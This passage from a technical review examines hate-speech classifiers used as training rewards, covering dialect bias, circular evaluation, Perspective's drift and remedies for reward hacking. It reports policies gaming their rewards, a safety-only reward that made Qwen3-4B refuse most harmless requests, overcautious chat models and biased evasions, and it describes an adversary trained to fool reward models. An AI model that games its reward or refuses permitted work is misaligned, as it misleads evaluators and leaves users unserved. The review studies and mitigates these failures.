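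The pattern changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written pairs. Six models scored the standard English versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets without a question, which is unusual input for a reward model. But the rule-based translations in the first test were only moderately natural, so some of the bias there may have come from strange spelling. It is also unclear how a fair reward model should score the two dialects. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

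The problem extends beyond dialect and identity words. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can reward harmful stereotypes.

### Filters and moderation tools today

Data filters still remove more text about some groups than others, though at ordinary settings the effect is much smaller than in Welbl and colleagues' strictest test. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mention named people. A classifier trained on Jigsaw data removed 0.9 percent of the mentions of Western women and 0.3 percent of those of Western men. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13 percent and 0.11 percent. Some of the difference came from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the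 filters removed.

A small loss of AAE text matters more because there is so little of it to begin with. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 collections of training text and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007 percent of the documents. Most of the automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep standard English than AAE.

Commercial moderation tools have the older bias too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that they rely heavily on identity words and flag too much speech about Black, LGBTQIA+, Muslim and Jewish people, while missing a lot of hate against other groups. Using one of these tools as a reward would make it harder to write about some groups and easier to attack others.

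### Refusals in current chat models

The most visible result of such errors in chat models is a refusal. Developers combine many kinds of training, so a biased refusal can't be traced to a particular reward. Refusals still show whether the finished product treats groups differently.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to complete about 2,200 Wikipedia sentences, changing only how the user introduced the request. When the user stated "I'm Black", it failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often than when the user was white. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Qwen 3, the other model they tested, never refused.

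In the paper's test, the model evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black, and the white and Singaporean profiles averaged more than 400 evasions each. Without a personal introduction, it evaded 116 requests in AAE and 95 in standard English. These counts suggest that the introduction increased evasions. The paper's main claim is instead that dialect works like a "jailbreak", because refusals almost disappeared when the user wrote in AAE without stating a race. But AAE did slightly worse than plain standard English, so the results don't show an advantage for AAE speakers. They also don't show the large penalty one might expect from the 2021 studies. The test put a single AAE instruction in front of standard English sentences, which is a weak imitation of how anyone writes.

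Other recent studies find that refusals depend on the subject, and that the errors no longer fall only on minorities. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that the social group in the prompt was one of the strongest influences on refusal in all four models. For Qwen, the most sensitive categories included sexual orientation, race, disease and disability. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused political questions 1.6 times as often for simulated users who seemed conservative as for those who seemed liberal. Refusals also varied with the user's race in the two Llama models tested.

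With requests for jokes, the bias can even favour marginalised speakers. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that refusals fell by about 16 percentage points when the speaker was blind, compared with requests that named only the target of the joke. Claude refused 20 points more often when a straight speaker wanted a joke about bisexual people. Treating speakers differently might be reasonable when they joke about their own group, but it is harder to justify for blind speakers, who were refused less often with every target tested.

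## Judging the result when the judge was the target

A classifier is a very poor judge of a policy that was just trained against it, although it is the easiest one to use because the developer already has it running. PPO changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, so a better score afterwards shows that the optimisation worked, and would appear even if the score had nothing to do with hate.

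### What different judges would report

Take the earlier filtering example, where a model's outputs are 10 percent hateful and the filter misses 5 percent of hate and flags 7 percent of harmless text. Filtering really cuts the share of hate to 0.6 percent. The table shows the share of texts that different judges would flag. The three classifiers have identical error rates on the original outputs and differ only in how many of the filter's errors they share:

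| Judge | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The filter itself | 15.8% | 0% |
| A classifier that shares four fifths of the filter's errors | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| A classifier with unrelated errors | 15.8% | 7.5% |
| A perfect judge | 10% | 0.6% |

An independent judge can understate an improvement as well as expose a false one. The classifier with unrelated errors catches nearly all the remaining hate but also flags 59 harmless texts, so by its measure hate fell by half, when it actually fell by a factor of about 17.

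If its error rates are known, a little algebra recovers the truth:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Correcting for the old error rates of a classifier whose errors are unrelated to the filter's gives an estimated hate-speech rate of 10 percent before filtering and 0.6 percent after. The same correction applied to the filter's own scores after filtering gives −8 percent, which is impossible. The filter's error rates have changed, because it flags none of the texts it has already passed, so its recall and false positive rate on them are both zero. Training by reward has a milder version of the same effect, so a developer can't use the reward classifier's old error rates to correct its scores on the trained policy.

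Even with an independent judge, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the developer believes the rate is 6 percent when it is really 7, the estimate of the remaining hate speech rises from 0.6 to 1.7 percent.

### TRL's published scores

Hugging Face published before-and-after scores for three models that it trained with the TRL recipe. Each model wrote 30 tokens in response to toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a toxicity metric scored 400 of these continuations per model. Dividing each drop by its standard error gives the last column:

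| Model | Before | After | Drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.9 |

The standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. For two independent samples of 400 texts with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 400). GPT-J's standard deviations were 0.30 and 0.28, so its standard error is about 0.021.

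The scores of the two GPT-Neo models very likely fell, because both dropped by more than two standard errors, which rarely happens by chance. GPT-J's score may not have fallen, since the 95 percent interval for its change runs from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.02. A developer would need about 3,700 texts from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as small as 0.019.

Both versions of each model probably continued the same comments, which can make a comparison more precise than this calculation assumes. But GPT-J's scores before and after training would need a correlation of nearly 0.8 for the drop to reach two standard errors, which is unlikely with randomly sampled text.

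The standard errors also leave out how much the result would vary if Hugging Face trained the models again. Hugging Face kept only its best models and mentions that larger mini-batches gave better results on the test set. If it used those results to choose its settings, the final scores probably overstate the models' performance somewhat.

#### Which classifier gave the scores?

According to the documentation, the scores come from the toxicity metric in Hugging Face's "evaluate" library. That metric uses the Dynabench classifier by default, so the table looks like a clear case of circular evaluation.

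The documentation links to a developer's own copy of the metric, and the script *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023) loads this copy with a classifier for Danish. The copy, which carries Hugging Face's copyright notice, looks for a label called "offensive" unless the user names another, and stops with an error if the model doesn't have it. The script names no label, and the Dynabench classifier's labels are "hate" and "nothate", so the script could not have run on that classifier with this version of the metric. The developers may have used a different version for the published table, so the code doesn't prove which classifier they used.

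The model card, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, says that the classifier detects whether a Danish text is offensive. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection* lists Facebook comments as its training data and defines "offensive" as containing profanity or an insult. The card for Hugging Face's official metric happens to show both classifiers on the same two English sentences:

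| Sentence | Dynabench classifier | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish classifier hardly distinguishes the two. (The Dynabench classifier's high score for the insult is a false positive for hate, since the target is one man.)

TRL's table is weak evidence whichever classifier gave the scores. If it was the Dynabench classifier, the models were judged by the same classifier that had supplied their training reward. If it was the Danish classifier, the judge was independent, but there is little reason to trust it on English. The drop for GPT-Neo 2.7B is too large to be chance, so that model's writing must have changed, perhaps towards fewer of the English swear words that Danish speakers also use, but it is unknown whether it became less hateful.

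Anyone who repeats the recipe today using the official metric with its default settings will evaluate the model with the same classifier that rewarded it. The online course's lab does this too, but with so few conversations that measured toxicity can rise or fall by chance. In the forum thread *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, one learner reported that the mean fell from 0.035 to 0.030. If that learner used the lab's 11 test conversations, the drop is about 0.3 standard errors.

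### Two studies with a separate judge

*Let the Models Respond* used Perspective to judge policies trained with the Dynabench reward. The share of toxic completions fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for RedPajama 3B and from 0.10 to 0.08 for Falcon 7B. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, since 0.13 percent of 5,549 prompts would be only seven completions.

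Assuming one completion per prompt, the drops are about 5 standard errors for RedPajama and 3.7 for Falcon. Both figures are imprecise because of rounding. Falcon's true drop, for example, could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03. On the harder prompts, Falcon went from 0.14 to 0.13 and may not have improved at all.

The separate judge also made it fair to compare these policies with the copies fine-tuned on replies to hate speech. Perspective rated the fine-tuned copies about as well as the reward-trained ones, or slightly better. The comparison would have been unfair with the Dynabench classifier as judge, because only the reward-trained copies had been trained to score well on it.

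*ZYN* used two judges, the Dynabench classifier and a classifier for tweets, on policies rewarded by Flan-T5's answers. The table gives the average reward score, which rises as training succeeds, and the share of texts that each judge flagged as hate, with its average hate score in brackets:

| Model | Reward score | Dynabench classifier | Tweet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, before | 0.27 | 6% (0.08) | 5% (0.10) |
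| GPT-Neo 1.3B, after | 0.50 | 5% (0.05) | 0% (0.03) |
| Pythia 410M, before | 0.29 | 11% (0.13) | 0% (0.07) |
| Pythia 410M, after | 0.74 | 2% (0.02) | 0% (0.02) |

Both classifiers' average scores fell for both models, but the classifiers differed in what they flagged before training. The Dynabench classifier flagged 11 percent of Pythia's texts and the tweet classifier flagged none, so a developer with only the tweet classifier would have concluded that Pythia wrote no hate speech even before training.

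The samples may also have been very small. *ZYN* used 64 test prompts in its experiment on film reviews, and the percentages above are consistent with 64 texts here too. In that case, the Dynabench classifier flagged four of GPT-Neo's texts before training and three after. It flagged seven of Pythia's before training and one after, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

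*ZYN* also describes a failure that the reward alone would not have revealed. In preliminary experiments, the reward was the raw logit for the answer "Yes". Training on it also raised the logits of related words, including "No", and the model soon collapsed. Rewarding the probability of one answer relative to the other fixed this. The result partly supports the earlier worry about rewarding a raw "not hate" logit, although a language model choosing among thousands of words is rather different from a classifier with two labels.

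### Why a second classifier can make the same mistakes

Two classifiers with different names may have learned from the same labels. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. If a developer trains a policy against Detoxify and then tests it with Perspective, a good score may only reflect the judgments of Jigsaw's annotators, which both classifiers learned. The evaluation of DExperts, a steering method, had a similar overlap. Its developers trained it on human-labelled comments from one of the same competitions and then used Perspective to grade the result.

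Classifiers trained on different labels can still have the same blind spots. The Dynabench classifier and Perspective were trained on quite different texts, so the RedPajama and Falcon results have some value as evidence. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, as the Dynabench target models often did. If the reward had pushed Falcon from open insults towards polite contempt, both classifiers might have scored the change as an improvement. Both also score a text without information about the speaker or what came before.

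Judges built from the same pretrained model could also make the same mistakes. Both of *ZYN*'s judges are versions of RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues found that test sets written to fool one model lowered the scores of others too.

A developer can use a set of labelled texts to check whether two classifiers make the same errors. If each misses 5 percent of hateful texts and their errors are unrelated, about 2.5 in every 1,000 hateful texts should get past both. If 40 get past both, the second classifier adds little.

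### A common judge that kept changing

For years, Perspective was the closest thing this field had to a common judge, which should have made results from different papers comparable. But Jigsaw kept retraining it, often without announcing the changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

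They started with RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that Perspective considered toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent decrease, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the correct figure from those counts is 46 percent. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did.

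Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but this altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were unchanged. HELM was only about six months old at the time.

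The effect can be as large as the improvements that papers report. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published score of 33.2 percent for expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the worst of 25 continuations. A few months later, Perspective scored the same texts at 23.6 percent. Only Perspective had changed, yet the relative drop was 29 percent, as large as the one in TRL's table for GPT-Neo 125M. A researcher who compared a newly scored model with UDDIA's published figure could have reported a big improvement where there was none.

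Using old scores for prompts and new ones for continuations causes a subtler error. Many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer do, so leaving them in the toxic group makes models look safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the measured toxicity of the models' continuations rose, especially for toxic prompts.

One recommendation is that authors publish their models' outputs with the scores and the scoring date, and rescore earlier outputs before comparing methods. A benchmark like HELM could keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model arrives. If the scores for that set change, every older model needs rescoring too.

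### After Perspective closes

That advice depends on having a working API. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody can use Perspective to rescore an old baseline or score a new model. Published scores from 2023 and 2026 will stay incomparable unless someone has already scored both sets of texts with the same version.

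Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It includes record identifiers but not the texts, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. The archive can't score new texts. It is mainly useful as a fixed reference, since researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see how closely its scores match Perspective's. Agreement on those texts wouldn't guarantee agreement on the output of a policy in training.

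For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They say researchers who use a language model as the judge should publish its settings and instructions. They also list ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Several would have prevented the problems above: every result should name a citable version, the developers should say exactly what the tool measures, and the tool should be independent of the systems it evaluates. Hartmann and colleagues also want scores to reflect how far people agree about a text, which a classifier's confidence doesn't measure.

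This position paper finds no available classifier with both reliable versioning and a clear definition of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers a "latest" model that can change without notice, much as Perspective did. The paper does not build or test a replacement, and it acknowledges that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

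Perspective's closure could make circular evaluation more common. The Dynabench classifier is an obvious replacement because it is free, has public weights, and is already the default in a popular toxicity metric. It would be a reasonable second judge for a policy trained on some other reward, as in *ZYN*, but not for one trained with the TRL recipe, which uses the same classifier as its reward.

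### What a credible check includes

Judging the result requires, at minimum, a judge trained on different data from the reward classifier, preferably one whose errors on the policy's own text are known. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation left out. This doesn't matter for 30-token continuations, but a chat model could be polite for the first 501 characters and abusive afterwards without affecting its score.

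People should then rate a sample from the whole range of scores. High-scoring texts, where Welbl and colleagues' raters disagreed most with Perspective, reveal the false alarms. Low-scoring texts are just as important after training by reward, because they include any hate that the policy has learned to get past the classifier. Finding it takes a lot of reading. If 0.6 percent of the low-scoring texts are hateful, a sample of 300 has about a one in six chance of containing none. Finding none in 300 shows only that the share is probably below 1 percent. A developer who reads equal numbers of texts from each band of scores must also weight the results by how common each band is, or the rare high scores will dominate the estimate.

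The raters can judge quality at the same time by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. A policy that has learned to answer everything with a pleasant platitude would pass any test for hate, but the raters should prefer the answers from before training.

Topic coverage needs to be measured separately. Hugging Face recommends comparing the fairness and diversity of detoxified models' outputs before anyone uses the models. The simplest way is to give the original and detoxified models the same prompts and count how often each mentions particular groups, but 400 texts per model are too few. A group mentioned in 2 percent of outputs would appear about eight times, and a fall to four could easily be chance. With 5,000 texts per model, the same halving would take the count from 100 to 50, a difference of about four standard errors.

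Each of these measures should come with an error bar. The most useful kind, which also takes the most compute, shows how much the results differ between policies trained with different random seeds. Scoring more texts from a single trained model shows precisely how that model behaves, but not whether the method would work again.

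## Ways to make the reward more reliable

Human adversarial rounds and a reward model that also learns to recognise identities both improve the classifier before policy training starts. Other remedies act during training, or replace the classifier altogether. Researchers have mostly tested these with general preference rewards, which come from a model trained to predict which of two answers people like better. Few of the tests involve hate or toxicity:

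| Remedy | What researchers tested it with |
|---|---|
| Capping the reward | General preference rewards |
| Ensembles of reward models | General preference rewards |
| Retraining on the policy's own text | General preference rewards |
| Retraining on automated attacks | General preference rewards |
| A language-model safety classifier as the reward | Safety labels that cover hate among many other harms |
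| Detecting reward hacking from the reward model's internals | General preference rewards, including some for harmlessness |
| Steering the policy's internals | Toxicity labels, partly on texts derived from hate speech |

### Limiting the pressure

A policy trained on the raw "not hate" logit keeps gaining reward after the classifier is already confident. A cap on the reward removes that incentive:

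capped reward = min(n − h, c)

Here *n* and *h* are the "not hate" and "hate" logits, and *c* is the cap. With a cap of 4, which corresponds to a "not hate" probability of 0.98, "I hate you" and the mild remark about a film both receive a reward of 4. Without the cap, "I hate you" would receive 8.9 and the mild remark 5.6, so training would favor "I hate you". The sentence that calls the film "terrible, dumb and stupid" still receives −1.1.

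A cap on the reward can keep training from making the hate that the classifier misses more common, though it can't remove that hate. In the earlier filtering example, the share of hate among the texts that passed could rise from 0.6 to 47 percent. If all those texts reach the cap, they earn the same reward and the share stays at 0.6 percent.

Rewards that reach the cap also stay equal when an algorithm such as GRPO rescales them, while rescaling can magnify tiny differences between uncapped probabilities. However, a low cap leaves the policy few differences to learn from.

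Clipping the reward has a modest measured benefit. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies for a chat model that had become too cautious during reward training and refused 23.4 percent of harmless requests. Clipping lowered this to 19.5 percent, and a KL penalty lowered it to 18.2 percent. Refusals of harmful requests fell slightly, from 89.8 percent to 89.2 percent with clipping and 88.2 percent with the KL penalty.

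Stopping training early also limits the pressure, but the developer can't use the reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. The developer can instead have an independent judge score a few hundred of the model's texts at regular intervals, then keep the version that scores best. This favours versions that the judge happens to overrate, so the final evaluation needs a different judge.

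#### Ensembles

A developer can also train several classifiers and give less reward to texts on which they disagree. Suppose three classifiers score two texts by the gap between their logits:

| Way of combining the scores | Disputed text (6, 5, −2) | Undisputed text (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 3 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.6 | 3 |

The mean gives both texts the same reward. The other two methods penalise the disputed text, which may be hate that two of the classifiers missed.

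*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in the gold-model set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that averaging helped little in that work. In their own experiments, too, an average of several reward models did about as well as the latest one alone. Using the lowest score worked better once the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

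Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement about an answer and the gold model's score. It was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement on them would mostly add noise, but −0.70 for answers written to exploit one of the models. An ensemble is therefore most useful against the strange texts that a policy might find late in training.

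For harmlessness, a plain KL penalty may work better than an ensemble. Miao and colleagues trained four language models with various rewards and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of InfoRM, their own reward model. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 49 to 57 percent of comparisons with a lowest-score ensemble and lost 13 to 20 percent. Against a single ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, it won 25 to 38 percent and lost 27 to 38 percent. The ensemble apparently had no KL penalty, but a developer could use both. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM beat the KL penalty by more than it beat the ensemble.

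Using the lowest score from several hate-speech classifiers as the reward can penalize more harmless texts than using a single classifier. If three classifiers each flag 7 percent of harmless texts and their errors are unrelated, about 20 percent of harmless texts get a low score from at least one of them. Many of those texts would probably mention minority groups. Combining the classifiers also does not correct the errors they share.

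### Retraining on the policy's own text

The Dynabench classifier learned from attacks by people, and a policy's text looks different. A developer can close that gap by labelling what the policy writes and retraining the classifier on it. Wolf and colleagues studied a loop of this kind for general preferences. Adapted to hate speech, the version that worked best for them would run as follows:

1. The current policy continues a set of prompts. In the first round, the current policy is the original language model.
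2. People label the continuations "hate" or "not hate" without seeing the classifier's scores.
3. The developer adds these texts to the labelled data from all earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a new classifier on the combined data, starting from the same pretrained model each time.
5. The developer resets the policy to the original language model and trains it against the new classifier.
6. The loop starts again with the new policy, until the labels reveal few new errors.

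People supply the labels here, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiment a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied them by choosing the better of two answers. Each round covered 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The KL penalty was extremely weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies could move far from the original model.

After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. After four rounds, policies that started from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergences. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

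Resetting the policy in step 5 was important. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its output had become less varied, so training had little variety to learn from. A better reward may therefore not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a bad one.

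Using human labels in adversarial training would be expensive for hate speech. If 0.6 percent of a policy's texts are hateful, annotators would have to read nearly 17,000 texts to find 100 hateful ones. Annotators could start with texts on which several classifiers disagree, but they would then see fewer of the errors that the classifiers share.

#### Training a model to attack the reward

Bukharin and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a second language model. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards this adversary for answers that the target reward model overrates:

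attack reward = R₁ − λ × R₂

R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is another reward model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only when R₁ is higher than the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt; otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward. The large λ pushes the adversary towards answers that the other reward model scores very low, not just slightly lower. With equal weights, the success rate in one test fell from 93 to 16 percent.

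Human judges found that 79 to 100 percent of the adversary's attacks on three leading reward models succeeded, meaning that the reward model gave the worse of two answers the higher score. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Ordinary policies, even when trained for three times as long as they should have been, succeeded only 18 to 24 percent of the time. Many of their answers were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

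Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attacks to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps. The best quality they reached rose only slightly, so the method mostly delayed reward hacking. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

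The method needs no human labels because it assumes that an answer with such a low R₂ is bad. That assumption is riskier for hate speech. Suppose the second classifier wrongly associates the word "gay" with hate. The adversary could then earn a high reward with a kind sentence about gay people, which the target rates as harmless and the second classifier rates as hateful. The method would add that sentence to the training data as hate, and the target would learn the second classifier's bias. Ilin and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their generator earned its reward through wrong labels. A hate-speech version would need people to check the attacks, though 1,000 texts per round is manageable.

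### Using a broader scorer

A hate-speech classifier trained on better data still won't measure general rudeness or take the prompt into account. Safety classifiers built on language models cover more kinds of harm and evaluate the answer together with the user's request. One of them, Llama Guard, gave scores near zero to refusals that the Dynabench classifier rated as toxic.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes using a newer classifier of this type, Qwen3Guard, as a reward. Its prompt contains a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and it generates a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. Hate speech falls under "Unethical Acts", which also covers insults, harassment and offensive language. A language model trained with this reward would therefore lose reward for much of the personal abuse that the Dynabench labels count as "not hate".

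The training data contain 1.19 million examples. Other Qwen models labelled many of them by vote, and their labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-annotated set. The team also wrote pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which serve the same purpose as the perturbations in the Dynabench data.

To find controversial texts for Qwen3Guard, the researchers trained a strict classifier and a lenient one by changing the proportion of safe examples, then marked the texts on which the two disagreed. Users can count these texts as safe or unsafe, and the better choice depends on the dataset. On English prompts from RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 92 if controversial texts count as unsafe and 75 if they count as safe. On ToxicChat, its F1 is 69 if they count as unsafe and 83 if they count as safe. Developers who use a broader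 classifier still have to decide what counts as harmful.

#### A policy that refused almost everything

Qwen trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen3-4B, on harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks. With the simpler of its two rewards, an answer earned 1 point if Qwen3Guard rated it safe and 0 otherwise. The other reward also used a model that scores helpfulness. With *w* for the helpfulness score, it was:

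- min(−10, *w*) for an unsafe answer
- min(−5, *w*) for a refusal
- *w* for any other answer

An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 would therefore earn 3 if it was safe, −5 if it was a refusal and −10 if it was unsafe. The researchers tested both policies on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, using two judges other than Qwen3Guard. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning, together with the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality:

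| Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. Some refusals were appropriate, because most of the prompts were harmful. But if the model had replaced only its unsafe answers with refusals, the refusal rate would have risen to about 48 percent by WildGuard's judgments, or 65 percent by Qwen3-235B's. So for roughly a third to a half of all prompts, the model refused where it had previously given a safe answer. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

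This reward was bounded, and both judges were separate from the reward classifier, but neither safeguard prevented the outcome. Refusing is easy to learn because the same few phrases are safe in reply to any request. A model that only continues text, like those in the TRL recipe, might learn to change the subject instead. A developer who measured only safety would have thought the experiment had succeeded almost perfectly.

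The combined reward fixed the refusals, but estimates of the resulting policy's safety differ widely between the two judge models. WildGuard classified 1.9 percent of its answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5 percent as unsafe. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent either, since a closely related model was used to help label Qwen3Guard's training data. The reward also counts every refusal as a failure, even when refusing is the right response, and the policy can exploit the helpfulness model as well as the safety classifier.

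Qwen doesn't report results for hate speech separately, so the experiment can't show whether this reward would reduce hate more reliably than the Dynabench classifier. *ZYN*, which used a written question as the reward, came closer to testing that. Developers can reword a written question or policy without collecting new labels. A classifier like Qwen3Guard may not follow a reworded policy as well, because its training data reflect one particular policy.

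### Detecting reward hacking

If a developer can't prevent reward hacking, it helps to notice it early. Miao and colleagues look for it inside their reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. During training, InfoRM learns to keep the information it needs to predict people's preferences and is penalized for keeping anything else about the text. This should make it discard irrelevant features such as length.

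The researchers then measure how far a policy's answers lie from those of the original model in this compressed form:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here *s* is the list of numbers for one answer, μ is the average for the original model's answers, and Σ records how much those answers vary in each direction. *D* is the Mahalanobis distance. If an answer is 3 units from the average, *D* is 3 in a direction where the original model's answers typically vary by 1 unit, but 1 in a direction where they typically vary by 3.

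An answer counts as an outlier if an ordinary answer would lie that far out less than 1 percent of the time. About 1 percent of ordinary answers should therefore count as outliers, and a much higher share suggests reward hacking. With a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 separately identified as overcautious, off-topic or padded lay much further out than the others. A developer could stop training when the share of outliers begins to rise.

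Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward, which made the most difference on harmlessness prompts. On those prompts, policies trained with InfoRM alone still got worse late in training. With the distance penalty, they won 34 to 45 percent of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 16 to 27 percent.

To use the alarm, a developer would have to train a new classifier with the compression step rather than add the alarm to the Dynabench classifier. In a standard reward model's internal representation, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even with a new classifier, the alarm would detect unusual text, whether or not it was hateful. It might catch a policy that answers everything with the same platitude, but it could easily miss a polite sneer that resembles the original model's normal writing.

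#### Splitting the reward into wanted and unwanted parts

Beigi and colleagues examine a policy after training, to work out what it learned to pursue. Their starting point is the formula for the optimal policy, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

If training has made an answer much more likely, the trained model has behaved as if that answer had a high reward. The researchers train a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. They use the network's score as the reconstructed reward, instead of directly calculating the ratio of the answer's probabilities after and before training. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores ranked answers much like the real ones, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

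A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks internal activity into a small number of active features. The researchers use it to express each score as a sum of contributions from those features. They collect examples of hacked answers and look for features that contribute far more to the reward on these examples than usual. For the overcautious chat model, they found 19 such features, which responded to stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety.

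Finally, they retrained the model with a reward that penalised these 19 features and kept the others. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for InfoRM. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent, so the model had not simply become more permissive.

The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of a problem, so it is unlikely to find problems that nobody has noticed. A developer who has noticed that a detoxified policy changes the subject whenever a prompt mentions Muslims could collect such cases and search for the features responsible. Nobody seems to have tried this with a hate-speech reward. The method also comes after training, when the developer has already spent compute on the flawed policy.

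### Working without a classifier reward

Some methods reduce toxicity by changing what happens inside the language model, with no reward to maximise. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervene on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They start with pairs of sentences with similar meanings, one toxic and one not. For each head, they estimate the probability that toxicity would appear with a certain feature of the head's output and disappear without it. They select the heads with the highest estimates and, as the model writes, shift their output in the direction that separates the non-toxic sentences from the toxic ones.

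With moderate settings, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score fell from 0.25 to 0.18 on prompts derived from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic statements, and from 0.30 to 0.21 on prompts derived from a dataset of implicit hate. These scores come from Detoxify, which may share Perspective's tendency to miss implicit hate, so the second result is less convincing than it looks.

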